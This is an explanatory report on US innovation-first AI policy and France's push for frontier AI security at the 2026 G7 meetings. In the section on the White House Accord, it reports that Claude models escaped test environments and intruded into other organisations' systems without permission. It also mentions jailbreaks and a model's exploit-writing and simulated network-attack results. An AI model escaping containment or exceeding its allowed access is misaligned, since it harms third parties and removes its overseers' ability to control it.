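# Marco Rubio's innovation-first superintelligence agenda at the G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris, November 2026

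## Background: the G7 foreign ministers and what Washington calls superintelligence

Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, arrived in Paris on 9 November 2026 for two days of talks with the other foreign ministers of the Group of Seven (G7). The G7 is an informal group of industrialised democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. On arrival Rubio called for talks on accountability at the United Nations and on an "innovation-first" approach to "superintelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence (AI) of every kind. US officials use "innovation-first" to mean that governments should put speeding the development and spread of AI before anything else, and should write few binding rules. The French government, as host, had spent the year treating the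 most capable AI models as a matter of international security that requires coordination between states. The two governments disagreed about AI policy, and by November they no longer used the same term for the technology.

### How the G7 works

The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. It began in November 1975, when the leaders of six countries met at Rambouillet, outside Paris, to discuss the economic troubles that followed the first oil shock. Canada joined a year later. The leaders still meet every year, with the 2026 summit at Évian in June, and ministers for finance, foreign affairs and other subjects hold their own meetings around the summit. Foreign ministers usually meet more than once a year. They prepare the summit's diplomatic business and later take up whatever the leaders left open, along with any crisis that has broken out since. They can publish their own texts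 without sending them to the leaders first, although each minister speaks for a government and rarely strays from what its leader has already said.

One member holds the G7 presidency each calendar year. The host government sets the agenda, decides which outside countries to invite and writes the first draft of any joint text. Officials from all the members then negotiate over the draft, often for weeks before the ministers meet. Writing the draft gives the host an advantage, since the other members have to argue for changes, but the host cannot overrule them. The G7 never votes, so a text issued in the name of the whole group needs every member's consent, and one government can block a sentence or the entire document.

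In 2018, hours after the Charlevoix summit in Canada, Donald Trump withdrew US consent to a communiqué that the other leaders thought they had settled. When Canada hosted the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, it issued a chair's summary instead of attempting a full communiqué. A presidency publishes such a summary on its own responsibility, and it commits nobody else. The leaders also agreed to several short joint statements on single subjects, including AI.

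A G7 text creates no legal duty even when all the members accept it, and parliaments do not ratify it or courts enforce it. It has force only so far as governments dislike breaking a public promise, or cite the text later when they write national policy or negotiate in bodies that make rules. Because governments have only the wording to cite or be held to, negotiators have good reason to care about a single noun.

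### The meeting of 9 and 10 November 2026

The ministers met about seven weeks before France's G7 presidency ended. France had pressed harder than any other member for AI security. The United States, the member that most distrusted new rules, was next in the rotation and would set the agenda in 2027.

France invited Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine to parts of the talks, according to *Rubio will discuss Iran, Ukraine, AI and more with G7 allies* (Lee, 2026). *Overcoming global challenges with strong partners*, by the German Federal Foreign Office, also lists South Korea's foreign minister and the head of the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency.

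War took up most of the agenda. German officials put Russia's invasion of Ukraine at the top, with particular attention to the "shadow fleet", the ships Russia uses to export oil despite sanctions. Next came the Middle East and the safety of shipping through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, where the conflict with Iran had driven up fuel prices. Sudan, China, Cuba and Haiti were also on the agenda. AI had its own meeting. The German Federal Foreign Office described its subject as the effects of AI on peace and security, which is much closer to the French framing than to Rubio's.

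Expectations for the Paris meeting were low. Rubio had hosted the foreign ministers of the G20, a wider group of large economies, in Atlanta just over a week earlier, and they had agreed on little. French officials signalled beforehand that there would be no joint communiqué in Paris either, Lee reported. A communiqué normally covers the whole agenda, so its absence left room for a joint declaration on one subject.

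The US delegation also arrived six days after midterm elections in which Trump's Republican Party lost control of Congress. Lee attributed the defeat partly to unpopular policies such as the Iran war. The Associated Press, in *G7 talks in Paris to focus on unresolved global crises* (2026), expected the allies to ask Rubio whether the administration would now shift its positions, including on AI. Rubio told reporters that the allies understood American politics and had experienced divided government themselves. There was little sign of a shift, and Trump's first big appointment after the vote made Stephen Miller, a hard-liner, White House chief of staff. A president keeps control of diplomacy whoever runs Congress, and the new Congress would not sit until January. The election affected the word "superintelligence" more directly, because only Congress can write it into law.

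### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Two technical terms recur in the dispute. The first, *frontier AI*, means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI or Anthropic. A model that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary next year, so anyone who wants to regulate or test frontier models needs a rule for identifying them. The G7's members have not agreed on one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies in part on the amount of computation used in training, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. The US government chose to measure ability instead. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported that, under a voluntary scheme from June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury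 and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a secret benchmark. The NSA would test new models against it and decide which were frontier models. Developers could ask in advance whether a model still in development was likely to qualify.

Researchers use *superintelligence* to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is largely about how such a system might escape human control. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had already argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor and leave humans far behind. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Alexandr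 Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

### The executive order of 29 September 2026

The US government's use of the term has a different and much shorter history. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI should have a new name because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September, about a week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order.

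The order requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the order applies, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms, as quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley Rein, 2026), from the law firm, explains that statutes, regulations, contracts and grants already in force keep their wording. The change binds agencies only as far as the law permits. An order that Trump signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps its title.

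In the order, Trump's lawyers gave the new term the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress enacted on 1 January 2021, found in title 15 of the U.S. Code. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The definition requires no particular level of ability, so it includes spam filters and software that recommends films. Its wording is almost identical to a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which all seven G7 countries belong, adopted in 2019 and later revised. US law therefore already defined AI in language close to what the allies had accepted.

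The reasons given for the change fit badly with that definition. According to the passages Giella quotes, today's "frontier systems" do far more than imitate human intelligence and so mark a new era. That argument concerns only a handful of the most advanced models, but the order applies the new name to every system in the statute. Trump has also switched between the two senses. On 4 December he called the technology "super" in general, then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

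A separate legal definition may follow. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation defining Super Intelligence, so when the ministers met in Paris the US government still had only the borrowed definition. The legal definition's prospects in Congress look poor after the midterms. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, guaranteed in early December that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier model at or near the "high bar" of superintelligence, which is the technical sense of the word.

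Giella found that most federal officials complied with the switch, but that some official pages mixed the two vocabularies. One was the page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, from Rubio's own State Department. It calls the initiative the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government did. The day after the signing, Dickey warned in *AI by any other name?*, a commentary for privacy and AI governance professionals, that organisations would have to manage two vocabularies, which might refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. Managing both is harder in diplomacy than in most settings, because a foreign ministry has no duty to follow a US executive order and may have its own settled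 use of "superintelligence".

### One sentence in two senses

Rubio's phrase about securing the future of superintelligence can serve as a test when used in a sentence a minister might propose: "The G7 should take an innovation-first approach to securing the future of superintelligence."

A reader who applies the executive order can replace the last word with "AI". The sentence is then about an existing industry, from hospital software to chatbots and frontier models, and "securing the future" most naturally means keeping that industry growing. An ally could object that the approach leaves the riskiest models without oversight. That would be a familiar argument about regulation, and each side would know what the other was talking about.

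A minister who took "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense would misunderstand the sentence, thinking it was about a machine that nobody is known to have built and that many researchers doubt anyone could control. An anxious minister would think the United States was proposing to build this machine fast, with safety coming second. A more hopeful one might focus on "securing" and conclude that the US government now regards superintelligence as a danger that states must protect themselves against, which is not far from the French position.

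The same difference in definitions could let the seven governments accept a negotiated text without agreeing on what they had promised. If they promised to test superintelligence before its release, the promise would cover no product now on sale under the technical definition, but almost any software that makes a recommendation under the American one.

In writing, spelling helps distinguish the two meanings, because the order uses two capitalised words and the technology industry usually writes one word in lower case. The difference disappears in speech and can be lost in translation. The Spanish news agency EFE, in *Rubio espera un G7 centrado rendición de cuentas en la ONU* (2026), translated Rubio's term as "súperinteligencia" and had to explain that this is how the White House refers to artificial intelligence. If a wire reporter knew the American usage on the morning of 9 November, the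 foreign ministries, with their embassies in Washington, very probably knew it too. Misreading was more likely among people who saw only a short post online, or who would read a G7 text years later without an explanation.

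## How the US innovation-first position developed, February 2025 to early November 2026

The policy behind Rubio's phrase predated the phrase itself. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later, Trump signed a new order that made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. A few weeks later, in Paris, foreign governments learned how the policy would affect them.

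### Vance in Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that Britain had begun in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title. Vice President JD Vance told the leaders there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and complained that Europe's privacy law imposed heavy compliance costs on small firms. He added that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

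Vance did not rule out US support for international AI regulation. He conceded that not all safety concerns would be dropped, and he asked for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it.

About sixty countries signed the summit's closing statement, including China, India and five of the G7's seven members. The United States and Britain refused. The non-binding statement called for AI that is inclusive, transparent, safe and sustainable, and for closer coordination in international governance. British officials said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Vance's speech suggests that the United States had nearly the opposite objection, since he feared that such coordination would lead to more regulation.

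A year later, the US and more than eighty other countries endorsed the declaration of the next summit in the series, in New Delhi. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. The New Delhi declaration was also voluntary, but it focused on economic growth and wider access to AI, which probably made it easier for the US to accept. US officials were evidently willing to sign an international text on AI if they liked its emphasis and it created no authority over American companies.

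### The Action Plan and the export programme

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Rubio was one of three officials who signed the introduction, because he was national security adviser as well as Secretary of State. His call for an innovation-first approach in November 2026 restated the plan's position.

The plan's domestic policy rested on the view that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It proposed removing federal rules that slow development, speeding up permits for data centres and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The last of its three parts, "International AI Diplomacy and Security", covered foreign policy. Under the heading "Export American AI to Allies and Partners", the plan offered American hardware, models, software, applications and standards "to all countries willing to join America's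 AI alliance". It warned that those countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States failed to meet their demand.

Under its next heading, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", America's AI Action Plan listed the G7, with the UN, the OECD and the G20, among the bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI. It said that too many of these efforts had favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It told the State and Commerce Departments to argue in these bodies for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Rubio's department had been under that instruction for more than fifteen months when he flew to Paris.

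Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the three orders Trump signed to accompany the plan. One told federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, another sped up the building of data centres, and the third created the American AI Exports Program. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a foreign buyer needs to run AI, from chips and cloud services to models and applications for users such as hospitals or ministries. Groups of companies propose packages, and the Commerce Department chooses which get priority. Federal lenders can then help the chosen groups, and a body chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates those lenders. Rubio therefore had a commercial task as well as a diplomatic one, and several of the ministers he met in Paris represented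 countries that the programme treated as customers.

The plan also had restrictive parts. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) identifies export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening as the tools the administration meant to use against foreign adversaries. The plan also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

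### From "hoax" to the White House Accord, September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Some company heads, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began to call for a slowdown.

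Trump answered them on 14 September with a day of posts on Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the warnings to those about climate change. He also argued that he himself was a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

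Vance took a more careful line in the same days than Trump, who was calling the danger a hoax. Like Trump, he was suspicious of AI companies' calls for regulation, and he described their campaign as a "Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. But he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

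Trump objected more firmly to foreign control of AI. On 22 September he rejected "globalist" control and promised that the United States would keep racing for undisputed leadership (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

A week later Trump brought the heads of the industry to the White House. That morning, at the launch of a government chatbot, he promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and refused to support calls for "guardrails". By evening he had published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safeguards he had signed with six companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president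 Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also met Trump that day but is not on the list.

The Accord fills one page, plus a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in turn:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They have to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
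2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories wrote only that turning the four layers into law might make sense "over time", and the Accord itself creates no regulatory requirement. Its one-page text includes no test for which models count as frontier and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Findings go to the company's own directors, who may not want to delay a product.

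Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and compared the document to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Outside experts also disagreed. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents, since the consequences would grow as the models improved. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them, so the Accord may improve safety only modestly. The external audit and the board committee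 may be the most useful additions, depending on who the auditors are and what they get to see.

### A task force, Atlanta and "I don't mind guardrails"

At the signing Trump had spoken of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By choosing Clayton rather than his science adviser or the Commerce Department, Trump gave oversight of AI to a national security official, which brought the American arrangement a little closer to the French view. The task force could press companies to keep their promises, and in December it would set the Accord's first deadlines, but it had no new law to enforce.

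Rubio had a chance to win wider support at the end of October, when he hosted the G20 foreign ministers in Atlanta. AI fitted the themes the United States had chosen for its 2026 G20 presidency, which included lighter regulation and new technologies. But the ministers agreed on little, and Lee does not mention any discussion of AI or agreement on it. Even if AI came up, Rubio left for Paris without a G20 text to cite as a model.

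In early November, around the time of the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This reversed the position he had taken in his posts of 14 September on whether the risks were real, but his policy had changed less. Vance had attached much the same condition to new rules in September, and Trump himself had signed safeguards on the day he refused to support any. Almost any binding rule delays a developer somewhat, and Trump did not explain how much delay would count as falling far behind, or who would measure it. After his remark, the allies could discuss safeguards with Rubio without first having to argue that the risks were real.

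### The argument for innovation-first and its objections

The administration's case rests on four independent claims, about China, economic growth, the allies and the drawbacks of early rules. Some are much stronger than others.

Trump describes AI as a contest between the United States and China that will have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". The Action Plan argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and get most of the economic and military benefits. By that reasoning, a rule that slows American developers but not Chinese ones would give China part of the US lead and gain nothing in return.

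Critics reply that the race is itself a source of the danger. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that race dynamics were "driving unsafe decision-making by frontier AI developers". A company or country that fears losing by a month has a reason to skip a month of testing. Finishing first would not help if the developers could not control the model they had built. Trump also insists that the United States is "leading by a lot", which weakens the case for haste, because a country that far ahead could slow down a little. Nor has his administration always treated every advantage as decisive. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

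The administration's answer to calls for a pause is that China might not join in. Vance made this point in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, saying he worried that Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. Officials defended chip sales to China by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The argument against a pause is a good one if the United States would be stopping alone, but it is much weaker against testing and audits, which need not take long, or against an agreement that includes China. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Trump played it down a few days later: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." But he had agreed to it, so his government evidently thought some risks were worth discussing with China during the race.

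Trump wanted AI developed without restraints both for economic growth and to beat China, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Investment in AI data centres and computing equipment was already supporting the American economy that year. It had sped up growth and raised share prices, and Trump expected far more to come. A country that regulates early risks losing this investment to one that doesn't.

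People disagree about who gains from the investment and who bears its costs, though nobody seriously disputes the investment itself. The stock market gains that Rugaber and colleagues describe went mainly to Americans with higher incomes, while Republican and Democratic towns across the country were fighting the data centres planned for them. Pascal complained that the public bears the costs of the developers' decisions, and he proposed legal liability and regulation as the remedy. Economists would call this an externality. A company that does not pay for the accidents it causes will take too many risks, however much it invests. On this view, growth figures cannot show whether safety rules are worthwhile, because they leave out the damage.

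Trump's reply dealt with only part of this. He announced that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or to cut energy costs, predicted that data centres would become "very popular", and warned that companies would otherwise have to build them abroad. That may satisfy some neighbours, but it would not compensate a firm whose systems a runaway model had broken into. Huang gave a better answer at the White House, arguing that trust and innovation do not conflict because "safety is how trust is earned". His argument supports safeguards but gives no reason to make them voluntary.

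The third claim is that the United States gains influence when allies buy American AI. If friendly governments use it to run their hospitals, armies and tax offices, the argument goes, American companies earn the money and American standards spread without a treaty. The administration says the alternative is Chinese technology, which brings Chinese influence. In his Paris speech, Vance had warned governments that partnering with authoritarian states would mean chaining their countries to a master who wanted to infiltrate them.

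A G7 ally that buys its chips, cloud services and AI models from one country has reason to worry about dependence, because that country can cut off its access. The risk became real in June 2026, when Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. The restriction also made the US export programme less attractive, because buyers will pay less for a service that a foreign government can withdraw.

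Kratsios had tried to answer the worry in New Delhi, before the June restriction. He argued that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available, and that countries that wait until they can build everything themselves will fall behind. He had a point, since few of the allies can match the leading American models, and a weaker domestic system would do little to reassure them. But an ally that accepts his argument could still want a promise that access will continue. An innovation-first policy does not include that promise, and the administration's own security controls make it harder to give.

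In 2025 Vance argued that governments which regulate a young technology will guess wrong, and that the paperwork will protect large firms from small ones. Trump raised a similar suspicion in September 2026, when he asked why AI bosses would ever want the government to regulate them, as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. The administration had already acted on the same view at home in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

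This claim has some merit, since large companies do ask for rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow. But the danger is much smaller if a rule covers only frontier models, because a company that can pay to train one can also pay for an audit. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because that evidence may come from an accident, and rules written in a hurry after a disaster are likely to be worse than rules written before one.

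The administration's best reply is the Accord, which lets companies try out the four layers first so that Congress can later turn what works into law and drop the rest. This is a sensible way to write technical rules, and the sentence about codifying the steps "over time" fits it. But that sentence gives no date or triggering event, so codification may never happen. Under the Accord, six of the richest companies in the industry will also meet regularly to decide what good practice is, and small developers have no seat. Vance's objection to incumbents who ask Congress for rules applies at least as strongly to incumbents who write the rules themselves.

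### The safeguards that the position allows

The administration's innovation-first policy included some safety measures. Under the Accord, six companies accepted outside audits and board oversight. Under the June order, developers could submit new models to the NSA for testing. The export controls were compulsory, and the government used them when it judged a technology too dangerous to share. Some of this had support from both parties. In a paper for a January hearing on the Action Plan, the House Science Committee (2026) noted that many recommendations in an earlier report, including more work on evaluating AI, matched the plan. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who rejects the name "SI", co-led that earlier report.

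The administration did not want a regulator whose approval a company would need before releasing a model, or an international body with authority over American developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. A G7 text that encouraged companies to test their models and hire auditors would have added little to what Trump had already signed, but one that obliged governments to require these steps would have gone beyond anything he had accepted by the time Rubio left for Paris.

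## How France made frontier AI security a G7 subject, May to October 2026

France dropped "safety" from the title of the AI summit it hosted in February 2025. In May 2026, while holding the G7 presidency, it made secure AI the first priority of the group's digital ministers, and by October the leaders and finance ministers had taken up the subject too. France issued the October text on frontier AI on its own responsibility, and that text described the dangers more plainly than the May declaration, which every member had accepted.

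### The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May

Digital ministers from the seven countries and the EU met in Paris on 29 May. Two days earlier, ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, had hosted its G7 counterparts there, with AI among their priorities, according to its *A look back at the plenary meeting of the working group* (2026). In a press file for the ministers' meeting, the Direction générale des Entreprises, part of the French economy ministry, argued that the digital sector's problems reach well beyond the G7's borders, and that multilateral work is a reliable way to agree on common reference points.

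The G7 (2026) ministers issued a joint declaration, so the United States accepted the whole text. The declaration named two ways in which AI could do harm. A model can have design flaws or security holes, and malicious people can use it for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers promised "a pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks". This wording gave the Trump administration an adjective very close to the one Rubio would use in November, while the declaration still included the dangers France wanted listed.

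They also called for AI that is "secure, responsible and trustworthy". In 2023, when Japan held the presidency and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, the usual phrase was "safe, secure and trustworthy". Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing" over safety may explain why "safe" disappeared. In Washington, "safety" had come to suggest regulation, while "security" suggests protecting systems from attackers and fixing vulnerabilities, which any government wants to do.

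The practical commitments were small. The ministers praised a revised form for developers to report how they follow the Hiroshima code. They also agreed to start discussions with the OECD and members of an international network of government bodies that test advanced models on making risk assessments comparable. This is useful because two governments can test the same model by different methods and get results that neither can use.

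The declaration devoted at least as much space to openness. A developer makes a model open by publishing some or all of its parts, usually including the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run and modify the model. The ministers wanted a shared vocabulary for degrees of openness because companies use "open" to mean very different things. They also credited openness with spreading AI to researchers and small firms.

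Openness and security conflict here. A developer that has published its weights cannot take them back if someone finds a dangerous use for them, and no government can order it to cut off a customer. The ministers mentioned "the management of possible risks" from openness without saying how to manage them. But weights that cannot be withdrawn also appeal to a country that buys most of its AI abroad, as the G7 found out two weeks later.

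### Why Mythos alarmed security officials

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to only a small group of users. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the company first limited access to Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies and agencies used the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems and browsers.

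Anthropic's tests explain the caution. Its engineers asked the April version, Mythos Preview, to write code that would exploit flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. It also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security.

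Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Mythos Preview on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, so the result does not show that Mythos could have broken into a well-guarded bank, but many hospitals, town halls and water companies are not well guarded.

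Attackers and defenders can both use a model's ability to find software flaws. A defender who finds a flaw first can write a patch, but some users take months to install it, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported a fear among cybersecurity experts that a model built to strengthen defences could "turbo-charge attacks" on the systems it was meant to protect. A head start for defenders reduces that danger, which is why governments cared so much about who would get access to Mythos and when.

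### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days before the Évian summit, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's account quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

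Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the order. The order did not require a general shutdown, but a company that sells access online does not normally check its customers' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI companies to consider how they would establish a user's nationality.

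Washington cited national security and gave no public details. Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* quotes Anthropic's understanding that officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If so, nationality was a crude test, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, while a hospital in Lyon that wanted to check its software lost the model along with everyone else.

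Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). He told an audience in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

### The Évian summit, 15 to 17 June

Macron had already arranged for company heads to join the leaders on the last day. Kirton (2026) notes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that G7 leaders had held a formal session with business figures during a summit only once before, when Nicolas Sarkozy invited internet executives to Deauville in 2011. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. So did the heads of much smaller firms: Cohere from Canada, Mistral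 from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reads the guest list as deliberate. Every member had a national company at the lunch, which suggested that none of them wanted to depend on the three American companies.

The leaders adopted nine statements unanimously, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, and Macron (2026) listed them in his *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. None of the nine was about AI alone. What the leaders agreed on frontier AI fills one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), a text mostly about trade imbalances and supply chains. They made three requests in it:

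- Finance ministers and central bank governors were to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies.
- The G7's cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, was to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate".
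- Cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups were to talk to one another more.

The leaders asked only for talks and information, set no deadlines, and wrote nothing about access to American models, the question everyone had brought to Évian. They explored common principles on access but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). Trump probably found the AI language easier to accept in a growth statement, because a risk to banks is a familiar economic problem that already has regulators.

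The request to the finance ministers led to plans for tabletop exercises on AI risks. The ministers met in Bangkok on 15 October, and Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plans the next day, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary crisis, such as an attack on several banks at once, to find out who would have to call whom. The ministers had not set a date for the exercises.

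### The trusted partners scheme

At the opening dinner in Évian, several delegates raised the ban with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Three diplomats described the idea that came out of these talks to Reuters, which published *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) during the summit. Washington would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban on foreigners. These partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China.

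Macron led the talks on the scheme and planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). He also discussed options with Amodei directly. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, France reasoned that attackers might use the models, but that allies without them would be unable to protect their energy, water, communications and health networks. The scheme was a compromise that would let the US government give allies access to its best models without opening them to the world.

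The leaders agreed on no text, so they publicly left the difficult points unresolved, including who would choose the partners, what a partner would have to promise, and when Washington could drop one. The plan then became outdated when the administration lifted its export controls on both models on 30 June. Chatham House reports that Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic resumed expanding Project Glasswing, which it had said would bring Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

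Within two weeks, the allies therefore had much of what they had asked for, but it came from a company's programme and a change of mind in Washington, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. A G7 agreement, even a non-binding one, would have given them stated conditions to plan around.

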